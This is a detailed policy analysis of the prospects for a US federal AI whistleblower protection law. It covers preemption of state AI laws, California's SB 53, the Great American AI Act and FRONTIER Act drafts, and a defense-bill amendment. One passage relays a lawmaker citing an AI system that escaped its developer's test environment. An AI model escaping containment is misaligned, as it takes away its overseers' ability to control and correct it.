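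Events in Tennessee suggest a different objection. Republican state senator Ken Yager had proposed safety and transparency rules similar to those in California and New York. After a call from the White House, he narrowed the bill to chatbots and assured a committee that it no longer regulated a company "simply because they are a frontier developer" (a company that trains the most capable models). Nebraska legislators did the same to a similar bill, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the two states reported that April. The common target seems to have been state regulation of frontier developers. If so, the Utah letter is poor evidence of how Trump would treat a federal whistleblower law.

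The federal bill fits the March recommendations fairly well. The White House wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard and no new federal rulemaking body for AI, and the bill would not create one. Some officials might dislike the lawsuits it allows, since the recommendations warn against "open-ended liability" and excessive litigation. That warning, however, appears only in a passage about children's safety. These are inferences, because the recommendations are about other subjects. The White House has had nineteen months to endorse the bill and has not done so, which suggests it does not actively support it.

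### Where the sponsors stand on state laws

The bill's fifteen sponsors disagree about preemption, though not neatly along party lines. For some of them, the only evidence is how they voted. The Senate vote of July 1, 2025 is much better evidence of a sponsor's position on state AI laws than the House vote in May, because the Senate voted on the moratorium alone, while the House voted on the whole budget bill, including its taxes and health spending.

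| Sponsor | What they have done | Probable position on preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte | Voted for the budget bill; has drafted preemption bills since | Supports it for AI development |
| Blackburn | Negotiated with Cruz, then led the vote to remove the moratorium; published a national framework in 2026 | Supports it if federal protections come with it |
| Hawley | Opposed the moratorium early and voted to remove it | Opposes it |
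| Grassley | Voted to remove the moratorium | Unclear beyond that vote |
| Coons, Klobuchar, Schatz, Slotkin | Voted to remove the moratorium | Oppose a broad moratorium |
| Moolenaar | Voted for the budget bill | Unclear |
| Lieu, Gottheimer, Foushee, Harder, Levin, Vindman | Voted against the budget bill | Probably oppose a broad moratorium, but may accept narrower terms |

Obernolte is the clearest example of someone who supports both the whistleblower bill and preemption. In June 2026 he and Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would also protect AI whistleblowers.

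Someone who thinks Congress should write the rules for AI development because it crosses state borders has good reason to want a federal whistleblower law. Congress would need to hear about dangers that state regulators could no longer pursue. When the White House published its recommendations, Obernolte said the country needed "clear, responsible guardrails for AI" as well as technological leadership, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House AI Framework Prioritizes Innovation, Calls for Fewer Barriers*.

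Blackburn's position is steadier than it looks, because she seems willing to give up some state laws for a federal law strict enough to replace them. When she abandoned the compromise with Cruz, she said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal ones on children's online safety and privacy. In March 2026, two days before the White House published its recommendations, she released her own draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The law firm Alston & Bird found that the draft generally matched the White House's priorities but differed on copyright, developers' liability and repealing Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

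Hawley is much harder to win over. He said in mid-2025 that he would work with Democrats to remove the moratorium, and he wants people to be able to sue AI developers. He sees state laws as one of the few existing restraints on large technology companies.

Several of the Democrats could probably accept preemption on better terms. Lieu's broader AI bill with Obernolte did not address preemption. Three of the whistleblower bill's sponsors, Lieu, Gottheimer and Foushee, also lead the AI commission that House Democratic leaders created in December 2025, so they will help decide what the party can accept.

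All fifteen can support the whistleblower bill because it leaves this question open.

### What state law protects now

California has the most important state protections for AI workers. SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at frontier developers. They can report to the state attorney general, to a federal authority, or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate, and the company cannot use a contract to stop them. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel.

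The employee must reasonably believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Ronickher and Rothberg, writing for Bloomberg Government, call this standard "prohibitively high" but consider SB 53 the best protection any state offers.

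The federal bill would cover many workers whom SB 53 leaves out. A nurse who reported dangerous doses, for example, would have no claim under SB 53, because a hospital is not a frontier developer and the harm might never reach 50 patients. SB 53 is better for workers who report a danger, because they don't also need to believe that the company failed to respond appropriately, as they would under the federal bill. Its anonymous channel may also help workers before anyone has retaliated, while the federal bill offers a remedy only afterward.

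Other state protections are mostly general. New York's whistleblower law, for example, covers private employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not AI is involved. Many states protect workers who report violations of state law, and this protection becomes more useful to AI workers whenever their state passes a new AI law. Courts in 47 states also let employees challenge a dismissal that violates public policy, according to *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, the December 2025 letter from whistleblower groups.

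The groups warned that general whistleblower laws would survive preemption but leave workers with "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist". They argued that preemption would also eliminate SB 53's protection for people who report catastrophic risks, which applies even when a company has broken no law.

Losing SB 53's protection would do the most harm, because few other laws cover such reports. But some protections would remain, so the groups overstated the effect of preemption when they wrote that it would strip "all these protections away". An engineer in New York could still report a danger to the public under the state's general law, and one in California could still report fraud.

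It is also unclear whether a moratorium would remove SB 53's whistleblower sections. The House text of May 2025 covered laws "regulating" AI models and systems. California could have argued that a ban on retaliation regulates employers, not models. A company could have replied that SB 53 applies only to AI developers and so is not a general employment law. The company's argument seems somewhat stronger, but no court has had to decide the issue. The White House's proposal to stop states from regulating "AI development" would raise the same question.

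Congress could settle with one sentence whether a federal law overriding state AI laws would also override state whistleblower protections. The Center for American Progress notes that the privacy bills Congress considered in recent years would have overridden some state laws and preserved others. Trump's executive order asked for a preemption proposal that would exclude child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI. It did not list whistleblower laws among the exclusions, but it left room for "other topics".

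States could also try to weaken the case for preemption by copying one another's whistleblower laws. Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* recommends this because companies would face one set of rules and workers would have the same rights wherever they lived. That may be harder since the Utah letter. The White House opposed Fiefia's bill even though it closely resembled California's law and would have made state rules more uniform.

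### Has the fight taken time away from the bill?

There is little evidence that the fight over preempting state AI laws hurt the bill by using up floor time. Both chambers passed other AI bills while that fight continued. Steptoe's tracker shows that the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, on January 13, 2026. The House passed the KIDS Act, a package that includes rules for chatbots, on June 29.

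Preemption has mainly been a matter for the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, while the whistleblower bill went to the House and Senate labor committees. Cassidy could therefore schedule a markup without resolving anything about state AI laws.

The fight has probably drawn some of the supporters' attention away from the bill. Obernolte has also worked on a broad AI package with Lieu and on preemption proposals with Trahan, both of which required negotiating with companies, advocates and other members. Whistleblower groups also had to defend state laws, and most of their December 2025 letter was about preemption. Some of this effort would probably have gone into finding cosponsors otherwise, though no sponsor appears to have said so.

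Others have blamed the general political climate. The Tech Policy Press article on state whistleblower laws predicted that Congress would not act quickly on the bill because of the administration's "broader push toward deregulation". Fiefia told NPR that Congress was gridlocked and "they can't act". The bill was delayed, as the article predicted, but the labor committees had enough other reasons to ignore it that deregulation may not have been the cause.

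### Has whistleblower protection become something to trade?

Members of Congress who want federal law to override state AI laws need to offer something in return. Whistleblower protection is an obvious choice because it is popular in both parties and puts little burden on companies.

Whistleblower groups ruled out such a trade in their December 2025 letter, which suggests they feared one. But they did not point to an actual offer, and they complained that supporters of preemption were not proposing strong federal protections at all.

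The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan put preemption and whistleblower protection in the same bill. Trahan's office described it almost as an exchange. According to ArcaMax, the office said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", resulting in "transparency, auditing, and whistleblower protection standards" that belong at the federal level. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce those standards.

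Two members were therefore willing to combine whistleblower protection and preemption in one draft, but this doesn't show that the protection persuaded anyone to accept preemption. The draft also included audits and risk plans, which would matter more to most Democrats.

A more worrying possibility for supporters is that members have deliberately held back the separate bill to trade it for preemption, though there is no public evidence of this. If Congress had already passed whistleblower protection, nobody could offer it in such a deal. Obernolte would have the clearest motive, but in April 2026 he and Lieu put whistleblower provisions in a bill without preemption, which would be an odd way to save them for a trade. Grassley and Coons likewise tried to add their language to the defense bill on its own merits.

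Whether it would be worth accepting preemption of state AI laws in exchange for whistleblower protections depends on which takes effect first. In a June 2026 critique of a framework that paired the two, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that Congress could displace state laws at once while the federal system took years to build. A ban on retaliation is less exposed to this problem than testing or audits, because the Labor Department could begin taking complaints soon after enactment. But the institute also found that the framework's whistleblower provisions relied on the term "severe risk" without defining it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act avoids this problem by using a phrase that courts and agencies already know.

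A trade might therefore give workers at frontier developers better protection from retaliation, because the bill offers double back pay and covers many more dangers than SB 53. But they would lose the state safety rules that a regulator would use to act on their reports. Under the bill, a worker who reported a lawful but dangerous practice would have some protection from dismissal, but the practice could continue.

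### Has it made people suspicious of every AI bill?

Opponents of preemption now have reason to check any broad AI bill for language that overrides state laws. Republican leaders tried to put such language into the 2025 budget bill and then into the defense bill, neither of which was mainly about AI. The response to the June 2026 draft suggests that opponents are suspicious of broad AI bills. Despite the draft's whistleblower provisions, House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer advocates also objected.

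Some critics would have disliked that draft even if it had left state laws alone. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but found that industry groups opposed it too.

This suspicion does not seem to extend to the whistleblower bill. Its text contains no preemption, and the groups most opposed to a trade still want Congress to pass it. In their letter, they call it a "federal floor", a minimum that states could exceed. Nobody is on record as refusing to cosponsor it for fear that leaders would later attach preemption. That fear could become relevant if the bill advanced, because House leaders could add preemption under an ordinary rule for debate. Doing so under suspension of the rules would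 be much harder, because the bill would then need a two-thirds vote to pass.

The suspicion matters most because the whistleblower bill may need to be attached to a larger bill to pass. Preemption of state laws is much of what the White House and many companies want from a broad AI bill, but including it would lose the support of Democrats, unions and perhaps Hawley. The whistleblower provisions are among the least disputed parts of such a bill, but once they depend on it, they will fail if it does.

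The debate has begun to shift toward narrower limits on state laws. The FRONTIER Act, from Obernolte and Trahan, would block new state requirements for developers only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, 2026, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, Broadband Breakfast reports. Whistleblower groups could accept that much more easily than a moratorium, but it might be much less satisfactory to the companies and Republicans who want a single national rule.

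## Could it pass as part of a broader AI bill?

The whistleblower protections could pass as part of a broader AI bill, but probably not before this Congress ends on January 3. The most prominent candidate, the Great American AI Act, contained a version of them when Obernolte and Trahan released it as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Seven weeks later, they introduced part of the draft as a bill without the whistleblower section.

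### What the Great American AI Act offers whistleblowers

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) runs to 269 pages and covers subjects including safety audits, AI lessons in schools, job-market data and the cooling of data centers. The whistleblower protections are in Section 113, which takes up about eight pages.

Section 113 would protect workers in nearly the same way as the bill. It would cover the same broad range of employers and have the same complaint procedure, remedies and limits on arbitration.

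But Section 113 protects a much narrower range of reports. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of security lapses, violations of federal law and dangers that a company has not handled properly. Section 113 covers only an "AI violation", which it defines as a violation of federal law related to AI. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, considers this "a serious defect" and describes Grassley's bill as the gold standard. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he adds that Trahan's office has signaled it might fix the problem in a later draft.

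*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead calls the section the best-thought-out part of the draft, because it covers the whole industry, workers cannot sign it away and it never expires. These strengths would not help an engineer who reported a danger that broke no law.

Section 113 might help that engineer because it also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the whistleblower law for federal employees, one of which covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A company would argue that this paragraph protects only federal employees. The engineer could answer that Section 113 deals with private employers, so the phrase would have no effect if the company were right. If a court agreed with the engineer, Section 113 would be easier to use than the bill in one way, because a worker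 would not also need to believe that the company had responded badly.

The sponsors do not seem to have meant this, however, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions only reports of "a violation of federal AI law". Because the cross-reference is ambiguous, few people would risk their jobs by relying on it.

Bullock also thinks a federal protection for reports of lawbreaking adds little, because California and other states already protect such reports. This somewhat understates its value, because Section 113 could stop companies from sending these disputes to private arbitration. States generally cannot do that, since federal arbitration law overrides state law.

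The draft would also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to follow their own published safety plans and to tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Employees could report a breach of either requirement as a violation of federal law. Both requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Section 113 would remain in force, but employees would have fewer kinds of violations to report.

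### Would it override state whistleblower laws?

For three years, Section 121 would stop states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before releasing it, such as setting its training objectives, training it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce general laws, common-law remedies, and laws about models already in use.

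Most state whistleblower protections would survive. New York's is a general law, and claims for dismissals that violate public policy mostly come from the common law, which Section 121 expressly leaves alone.

California's SB 53 is a harder case because it applies only to frontier developers. Section 121 would almost certainly override the law's rules on safety plans, but probably not its ban on retaliation, because the draft does not count firing an employee as development.

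Bullock does not say whether Section 121 would override state whistleblower laws, but his reading of it suggests that it would not. He expects courts to judge a state law by its practical effect rather than its wording. The Supreme Court did this when it struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. On this view, Section 121 would override a state law that a company could obey only by changing how it develops models. A company can obey a ban on retaliation without changing how it trains or tests them.

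Companies could reply that a court should treat SB 53 as a single scheme, because Trahan's office spoke of "federalizing" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as a whole. They could also point out that SB 53 protects only employees who assess or manage serious safety risks, and that the draft counts some of that work as development. California's argument would still be stronger than under the 2025 moratorium, which covered laws regulating AI models and systems in general.

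If California lost, its workers could have less protection than they do now. An engineer who reported a catastrophic danger that involved no violation of the law would lose SB 53's protection and might not be covered by Section 113.

### Who supported and opposed the draft

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Bullock quotes it as saying the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The commission's leaders, Lieu, Gottheimer and Foushee, all sponsor the whistleblower bill, but the draft's whistleblower protections were evidently not enough to win the commission's support.

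Unions, consumer advocates and industry groups also objected. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft for being bipartisan and addressing catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption. He said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax.

The draft also had supporters. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* endorsed the mandatory outside audits. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* backed the draft because the government has no neutral way to judge whether an AI product is too dangerous to sell. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, another LessWrong post, called it the best-drafted federal AI bill to date.

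Bullock agreed that the draft's safety rules were the best anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode too many state laws. He also noted that neither sponsor seemed to have the backing of party leaders. Most of the draft's admirers were commentators, who had no say in whether Congress voted on it.

### What became of it

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors, including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described the bill as the legislative text for one part of the Great American AI Act.

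The *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026) concentrates on the largest developers. It would require published safety plans and yearly audits from developers that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also face outside assessments of whether their safety measures are adequate.

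The sponsors also narrowed the preemption. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it now covers only the catastrophic risks that the federal rules would address and leaves states free to legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. That change won the support of Public Knowledge, one of the 22 groups that had asked Cassidy to move the whistleblower bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had also been concerned about the June draft. In a statement archived by Capitol Releases, Purser called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date but still asked for changes.

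But the new text dropped the whistleblower section, and *Congress moves at tech pace* found "not one word of it" there. The post points out that the FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident confidentially to the Commerce Department, but would not protect the employee if the company then fired them. The post exaggerates when it says these employees could not keep their jobs, because state law would still protect some of them.

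The omission is odd, given how the sponsors and their allies presented the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the AI system that had just escaped its developer's test environment and said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". An employee would often be the first to know about such an incident.

No sponsor is known to have explained why the section was removed. One plausible reason is to avoid review by another committee. The House sends a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it, so a ban on retaliation would probably have sent the FRONTIER Act to the Education and Workforce Committee, where H.R. 3460 is stuck.

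A broader AI bill would therefore not automatically bypass that committee. House leaders can set a deadline for a committee that handles only part of a bill, and the committee's chair can agree to waive its turn, but someone has to ask for either step. The Senate would be easier because it generally sends a bill to the committee in charge of the bill's main subject. For a general AI bill, that would probably be Cruz's Commerce Committee rather than Cassidy's committee.

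In late August, Subramanyam, the Virginia Democrat who spoke for the contractor bill, was pressing for a September markup of the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Even a successful markup might not have helped much, because none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

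Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version would not override stronger state laws. Trahan says the two are still talking, but Obernolte has not signed on to the new version, so the one pair of members who had agreed on both whistleblower protection and preemption no longer support the same text.

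### The other candidates

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. These are the broad ones from 2026 that could plausibly include whistleblower protections.

| Proposal | Main backers | Whistleblower protections | State AI laws | Progress by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Leadership in AI Act | Lieu, Obernolte | Yes | Not overridden | Introduced in April |
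| Great American AI Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Yes, for reports of federal violations | No state laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft from June |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Obernolte, Trahan, Franklin | No | Overridden on catastrophic risk | Introduced in July |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | None reported | Stronger laws survive | Published without Obernolte |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Blackburn | None reported | Probably overridden in part | Draft from March |
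| Senate negotiators' draft | Senators negotiating a framework | None reported | Overridden | Reported in September |
| Cantwell's framework | Cantwell | None reported | Unclear | Published in October |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | None reported | Stronger laws survive | Newly introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | None reported | Stronger laws survive | Discussion draft |

"None reported" is weak evidence that a proposal leaves out whistleblowers, because a short news article could easily skip a section like Section 113, which filled eight of 269 pages.

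Hashim and colleagues treat the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act as the three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who joined the Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. A ban on retaliation would be especially useful during that time, because employees would know about problems and the evaluators would not yet be there to find them.

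The Senate has moved less openly. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Four days later, Stan (2026) relayed a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* about a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Both articles probably describe the same effort. In December, Hashim and colleagues did not mention it among the serious bills, so it seems to have lost momentum.

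On October 16, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written and been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. After safety advocates objected, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). It is unclear whether the draft dealt with whistleblowers. If it did not, the revision would give the company an easy chance to show whether it supports protecting them.

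The American Leadership in AI Act is the only proposal in the table known to protect whistleblowers without overriding state laws. That should make it the least divisive way to pass the protections. But it offers little to the Republicans and companies that want a single national rule, and they have the most reason to get a broad AI bill passed.

### The case for accepting preemption

People who would accept some preemption of state AI laws want a whole federal system in return. Nobody is known to argue that whistleblower protection alone would be worth giving up those laws.

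Bullock argues that only the federal government can regulate the most advanced AI well. Illinois, for example, has passed a law that will require safety audits, but the developer will pay the auditor and the law gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules. Bullock expects auditors there to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors, ban conflicts of interest and set minimum standards. He thinks trading state rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting for strong federal rules on the same subjects would be "a very reasonable compromise".

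The same reasoning applies to whistleblowers, though Bullock does not make this point. An engineer's warning is more useful if it reaches officials who understand it and can act on it. A state attorney general's office may have few people who can judge whether a model's safety tests are sound.

Others put more weight on speed and clarity. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), an opinion article, warned Congress not to let "one politically divisive issue" sink the rest of a federal framework, since nobody knows where the legal limits are. Ripon Advance reported that Obernolte and Franklin likewise presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

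The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, while Section 113 had no end date. Workers could therefore have kept the federal protection after the states regained their powers.

### The case against

The whistleblower groups wrote in a December 2025 letter that the protections "must never be traded for preemption" (Transparency International U.S., 2025). One reason they gave was that workers could not trust anyone to act on reports of conduct that no longer broke a law.

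This argument is stronger against Section 113 than against the bill, because Section 113 would usually protect workers only if they reported a violation of federal law. The June draft would have created some new federal duties, but mostly for the largest developers and only for three years.

Bullock's main objection is that a three-year ban would block new state laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when AI will probably be more capable and its risks harder to deny. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so he fears that the country could be stuck with the rules of 2026. Congress could also extend the ban.

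A coalition led by safety and consumer groups made a similar argument in a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026. It asked Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition also demanded binding federal safety standards, independent evaluations and the right of states to go further.

The coalition left whistleblower protections out of these minimum demands and mentioned them only among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and Design It For Us all signed the letter, and a year earlier all three had asked Cassidy to make the whistleblower bill a priority. If the bill's supporters would accept a framework without it, negotiators who need to shorten a text can drop it without losing much support. Obernolte and Trahan had already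 dropped it in July, and safety groups still praised the FRONTIER Act.

### Would the trade be worth it?

The June terms would be a poor trade for AI workers. They would get better remedies, but mainly for reporting lawbreaking, which many states already protect. Those in California could lose protection for reporting dangers that break no law, which the AI Whistleblower Protection Act was largely written to cover.

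In a better trade, Congress would pass the bill's full text, expressly preserve state whistleblower laws, and override other state rules only where a federal rule replaced them. Public Knowledge's change of mind suggests some opponents would accept narrow preemption. The whistleblower groups might still refuse. Their letter ruled out trading the protections for "sweeping" preemption, which could leave room for a narrower deal, but it also used the word "never".

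Democrats have little reason to make such a deal now. Hashim and colleagues expect them to take control of Congress in January, when they could write a framework that leaves state laws alone, though they would still need President Trump's signature. Republicans and companies that want preemption have reason to settle before then. But the three leading bills that preserve stronger state laws have only one Republican backer in total, and the House Democratic commission rejected the most serious bipartisan attempt to override those laws. Four weeks, including holidays, is very little time to resolve that disagreement, even if the parties disagree least about the whistleblower section.

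## Could it pass in the annual defense bill, and what happens after this Congress?

The whistleblower protections could still become law as part of the annual defense bill. As of the morning of December 7, 2026, congressional leaders had not published the bill's final text, and no news outlet is known to have reported that it includes the protections. If the bill passes without them, the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress, which begins on January 3 with Democrats in control of the House.

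### What Grassley and Coons filed

Grassley and Coons filed their amendment on June 24, 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it as Senate Amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027, with the note "ordered to lie on the table". This means the amendment is still available if its sponsor later asks for a vote.

Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's protections nearly identical to the bill's. They say it improves on the bill by covering contractors as well as employees and by providing meaningful remedies against retaliation. Neither seems new, because the bill already covers independent contractors, as BillTrack50 notes in its summary, and already offers reinstatement and double back pay.

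The more important difference is that, as part of the defense bill, the protections would not need a markup in Cassidy's committee or 60 Senate votes of their own. But if the wording is as close as Sayidali and colleagues suggest, they would still be a labor law that applies to private employers in general, including many that do no military work.

Filing an amendment is easy. Senators filed more than 370 amendments to the defense bill on June 24 alone, and by July 13 the numbering had passed 6,650, according to the Congressional Record. Most amendments never get a vote. An amendment normally gets one only if party leaders agree to allow it, or if the senators managing the bill include the amendment in a package of uncontroversial amendments that the Senate adopts together.

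Grassley sponsored or cosponsored at least ten of the amendments filed on June 24, so he may have to choose which ones to press hardest in private talks.

None of the bill's five other Senate sponsors signed the whistleblower amendment when Grassley filed it, although all five signed other amendments that day. One of those amendments, led by Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, had 21 senators behind it, including Hawley, Schatz, Slotkin and Coons. Grassley and Coons may not have asked the others to sign, since late amendments often have only one or two sponsors. But having few supporters doesn't help an amendment when negotiators have hundreds of requests to sort through.

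### Why the Senate never voted on it

On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up the defense bill, ten votes short of the 60 it needed, so it did not get to consider amendments. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Democrats blocked the bill over President Trump's war in Iran, which began in February. The dispute had nothing to do with the whistleblower amendment.

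| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| June 4, 2026 | The House Armed Services Committee approved its version |
| June 24 | Grassley and Coons filed their amendment to the Senate version |
| July 14 | The Senate fell ten votes short of taking up its version |
| July 22 | The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, by 216 to 212 |
| December 3 | Majority Leader Thune began moving a bill to carry the final text |
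| December 11 | Government funding runs out |
| January 3, 2027 | This Congress ends |

The House Armed Services Committee approved the defense bill after a series of political fights over the war and other matters, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). House Republicans then passed it with almost no Democratic votes. They also adopted a rule attaching it to the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter ID requirements. Senate Republican leaders said they did not have the votes to pass that act.

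Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that the amendment gave the whistleblower proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. That was probably right, because no committee had acted on the standalone bill. But the chance was still poor, because the Senate had failed to open debate on the defense bill five weeks earlier.

### How the negotiators write the final bill

If both chambers pass a defense bill, they can appoint a formal conference committee to settle the differences. If the Senate has not passed one, the leaders of the two armed services committees usually negotiate in private and bring back a finished text. The full Senate had not passed its bill by mid-October, so *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version.

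Congress finished a defense bill this way in 2022. The Senate never voted on its own version, but its committee leaders put together a large package of senators' amendments for the negotiators to consider. That November, while negotiators were working on a final text, Kevin McCarthy, the Republican who was about to become speaker, threatened to delay the bill until the next year (Harris, 2022, *McCarthy threatens to hold up key defense bill until next year*). Congress still passed it in December.

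Grassley and Coons therefore don't strictly need a floor vote. The negotiators can include an amendment that the Senate never adopted, which is how many senators get their proposals into the bill, but they can also ignore it. The Senate committee's text evidently lacked the protections, since Grassley and Coons filed an amendment to add them. If the House bill lacks them too, neither chamber's negotiators have to defend them.

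Before accepting a provision on a subject outside defense, the armed services leaders normally also want agreement from the chairs and senior minority members of the House and Senate committees that handle that subject. Party leaders can override this custom, but it keeps other committees' disputes out of a bill the negotiators need to pass.

The people to ask about this amendment would probably be Cassidy and Sanders in the Senate, and Walberg and Bobby Scott, a Virginia Democrat, in the House. If the protections went into the defense bill, Cassidy and Walberg wouldn't have to hold a markup, but each could still say no in private.

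Last year's defense bill included language from a bill to give federal survivor benefits to the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). The firefighter bill had 175 House cosponsors, while the whistleblower bill has seven. The Justice Department pays those benefits, so the Senate Judiciary Committee had jurisdiction and Grassley could give its consent himself, whereas the whistleblower amendment needs Cassidy's consent.

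Cassidy is willing to use the defense bill for his own proposals. He filed at least four amendments to it on June 24, including one with Coons and Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican. The joint amendment gives Coons an opening to ask Cassidy for a favor in return, though there is no public evidence that he has.

### Where the protections could drop out

Negotiators could drop the protections at several points without anyone voting against them. The Senate's managers could leave them out of their package. A labor committee leader could object, or ask for changes that take too long to settle. The armed services leaders could decide that a new right to sue private companies isn't worth arguing over, and party leaders or the White House could insist on removing it in the last few days.

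If that happens, the public may never learn who was responsible. The explanatory statement that Congress publishes with the defense bill usually lists provisions from the House bill and the Senate committee's bill that the negotiators rejected, but it would not normally list an amendment that the Senate never adopted.

Grassley and Coons could make the amendment easier to accept by limiting it to companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. The armed services committees already handle whistleblower rules for defense contractors, so the labor committees would have a much weaker claim to be consulted. But employees of those contractors can already report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, so the limited amendment would mainly help people who report stolen AI or threats to national security. It would do nothing for workers at companies without defense contracts, making it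 much narrower than the original bill, which is meant to cover the whole economy. Still, the 2020 money-laundering law, which left out many banks, suggests that a narrow protection can be a useful start.

### The position in early December

The defense bill now needs another bill to carry it. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune filed a motion to advance a shell bill, a placeholder whose text the Senate can replace later. Thune wants it to carry the defense bill, the farm bill and a stopgap measure to keep the government open after December 11, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Starting with a shell lets the Senate begin its slow debate procedure before negotiators finish.

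Thune said the defense bill had come together well enough to pass "if we have a legislative vehicle for it to ride on". This suggests that the armed services leaders had settled most of their text, which would lower the chances of any proposal they had not already accepted. Thune said the text of a deal could come out that weekend.

It had not appeared by early Monday, December 7. Political Wire's *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms* (2026), quoting Politico, reported that senators might release it that day and that Thune had scheduled a first procedural vote. House Republican leaders preferred instead to pass a stopgap on its own that week and consider a package with the defense bill the week after. Political Wire's *Thune Tests Johnson with Senate Megabill* (2026) quotes Punchbowl News as saying that House leaders were balking at the Senate's plan.

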